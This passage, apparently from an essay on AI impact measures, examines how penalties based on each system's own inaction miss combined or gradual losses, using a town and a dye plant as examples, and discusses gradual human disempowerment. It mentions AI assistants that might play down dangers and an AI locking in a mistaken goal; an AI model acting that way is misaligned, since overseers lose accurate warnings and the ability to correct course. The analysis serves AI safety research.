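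Some slow losses consist of a small, repeated chance of a sudden loss. Suppose only one engineer is left who could retrain the town, and every week that the AI runs the pumps there is a 1.5% chance that she gives up and leaves for good. The chance that she is still there after 50 weeks is again about 47%. If the penalty depends on the loss the AI predicts, the AI receives a small penalty each week. If it depends on a measured drop instead, the AI receives no penalty until she leaves, and then the full penalty is assigned to whatever the AI did that week.

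### When the loss would have happened anyway

The dye plant's redesign cut the operator's unassisted success rate from 0.90 to 0.25. Suppose the plant has two AI systems, either of which would have carried out the same redesign if the other had not. Neither system has caused a loss compared with its own inaction, so neither is penalized. The loss of 0.65 appears only when the outcome is compared with what would have happened if both had been inactive.

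A commenter on Turner's non-obstruction proposal pointed out that one person can create the same problem. If the AI fails to start, its owner may reboot it or switch on a very similar one. People's attainable utility is then almost the same whether this AI is on or off, so it could hardly count as obstructing anyone.

Turner replied that his comparison should be read a bit more reasonably. He meant what the designers could achieve by their own power, perhaps within a month, and in that case he wouldn't be tempted to switch on a similar AI. That is a fair answer for a person thinking the question through, which is the only use he intended for the idea. But a penalty that an AI calculates would need an exact rule about which other systems to leave out. If the rule leaves out only near-copies, a rival company's different system still provides the excuse. If it leaves out all AI, the newest system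 in the dye plant is penalized for a loss of 0.65 that happened before it was installed.

The reader who worried that a non-obstructive AI would keep quiet about a good compromise also objected to the baseline more broadly. The reader argued that people will probably become very powerful with or without this particular AI, but may aim that power at the wrong goal. For instance, they might accidentally release another AI that builds a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. By default, people would then be very able to achieve that goal and much less able to achieve the others. Because a non-obstructive AI must not make any goal less attainable than it is by default, it would have to protect the hairstyle utopia, and might even lock it in before people see their mistake. It would choose an outcome that gains 1 on that goal over an outcome that loses 1 on it but gains 10 on every other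 goal.

The town could have the same problem. Suppose the council, without its present AI, would have bought a rival system that ran the buses almost perfectly but left residents with a 10% chance of working the pumps by hand. Attainable utility by default is then 0.99 for the buses and 0.1 for the pumps. An AI that offered 0.95 for the buses and 0.8 for the pumps would fail the test, while one that only matched the default would pass.

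Turner disagreed that people's default abilities are so uneven. He expected people to find reasonable ways of pursuing most goals if they tried their hardest. He accepted that the criterion protects whatever peaks exist in those abilities, and that an AI could and should do better. He also suggested relying on a small tolerance. The reader agreed that the likely cases would be solved if people kept at least 98% of their default ability for every goal, because even a few thousand years of careful reflection before choosing a goal probably wouldn't reduce that ability by 2%.

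The tolerance doesn't help the town, where the better AI gives up about 4% on the buses. Turner's expectation that people can pursue most goals reasonably well is least convincing for people who no longer understand their situation. The reader had proposed assuming that people without the AI know everything it knows, but came to think this would make matters worse. The AI could then leave people in a position that only a well-informed person could survive, and the measure would not detect the problem.

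### A limit on every system

In the same exchange, Turner granted that a group of AI systems might together push the world in a bad direction even if none of them obstructs anyone. He had been more hopeful in 2018, when he answered Christiano's prediction of a world that people gradually stop understanding. He wrote then that a solution to low impact would stop each AI from pushing the world more than a small amount in any direction. He added that, with a good measure of impact, the combined effect of many systems would be no larger than the sum of their individual limits, which would help slow the process.

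A measure based on each system's own inaction doesn't have that property. In the dye plant with two systems, each system's measured impact is 0, but the combined loss is 0.65.

Even with a measure that added up properly, how long a limit on each system protected the residents would depend on the number of systems. Suppose each system may remove 1% of the residents' original ability a year. With five systems, that ability would last at least 20 years, but with 50 it could be gone in two. Delay is still valuable because it gives people time to run tests and train engineers, but they could count on it only if somebody limited the total loss as well as each system's share.

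Competition makes even the individual limits hard to keep. When overseers held a coding model to a 5% rate of security flaws, it solved only about half as many problems, and a company that accepts such a drop in performance may lose customers to one that doesn't. If unrestrained companies start with 10% of a market and grow by 20% a year while restrained ones grow by 10%, the unrestrained companies will have about 39% of the market after 20 years, even if no company abandons its limit. Christiano expected people to feel unable to pause because they didn't trust others to wait, and Turner's reply doesn't remove that pressure. Limits on individual systems would probably slow the loss if a regulator imposed them on everyone, but much less if companies adopted them one at a time.

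*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how conversations with AI can disempower people, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs working alone. If teams in which the humans have little real say are more efficient, they may win economically and culturally important work from people who still make their own decisions.

### Institutions that no longer need people

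Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how losses of this kind could spread through a whole society even if no AI seeks power or disobeys its instructions. States, companies and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, the institutions have less reason to respond to people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. Institutions that keep people involved anyway may lose out to those that don't.

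Each replacement may not cause an equal share of the loss. Suppose the town's 200 council workers can make the council reconsider a decision by striking, as long as at least 60 of them do work it can't manage without. Replacing 140 of them with AI leaves that ability intact, but replacing one more ends it. A penalty on single actions would assign none of the loss to the first 140 replacements and all of it to the 141st, even though that replacement was no different from the others. Finding such thresholds is one of the research priorities that *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* takes from Kulveit and colleagues.

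*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also describes decisions to delegate that are each reasonable but together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change course. People could keep formal authority after losing real influence. The paper calls this loss permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. A low score today wouldn't be enough to show that, and someone would have to test whether the residents could still regain their influence.

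*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the best objection here, arguing that people can respond to a gradual loss as it emerges. They will understand the problem better once it has begun, and they will have more reason to solve it as it gets worse. If AI systems are well aligned, leaders can also ask them whether the present course ends in disaster and get a truthful answer. On this view, nobody needs to charge the loss to a particular action, because people will see the accumulated loss and act on it.

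Kulveit replied that people in charge on paper may not stay in charge in practice. Britain still collects customs in the King's name, though the King now has little say in them. Another commenter answered that the loss of this power was noticed at the time, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The history partly supports this objection, because those kings knew what they were losing and fought to keep it, but the town's residents may not know what they are losing.

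In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes each loss worse but leave out the public opposition and conflict that could slow or reverse it. He is probably right that people would not accept mass unemployment quietly. But he also stresses that people react to their interpretation of events, which may be wrong, as when a false rumour causes a run on a sound bank. People could therefore resist a harmless AI and welcome one that was eroding their understanding.

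*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that truthful warnings might not arrive, because people may prefer assistants that play down the danger and companies may stop selling assistants that make the companies look bad. It considers this story coherent but unlikely, and guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Even a truthful warning has to reach people who can judge it. A resident who can't tell a right explanation of the valve from a wrong one would have the same difficulty with a warning about the town.

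A loss can be easier to notice than to attribute to an AI. At the software company that doubled its output, researchers found the fall in human review in the company's ordinary records. But the change began with an executive's instruction, and hundreds of developers then decided for themselves how much to rely on AI. A penalty on what the AI did with each request would not have covered those decisions.
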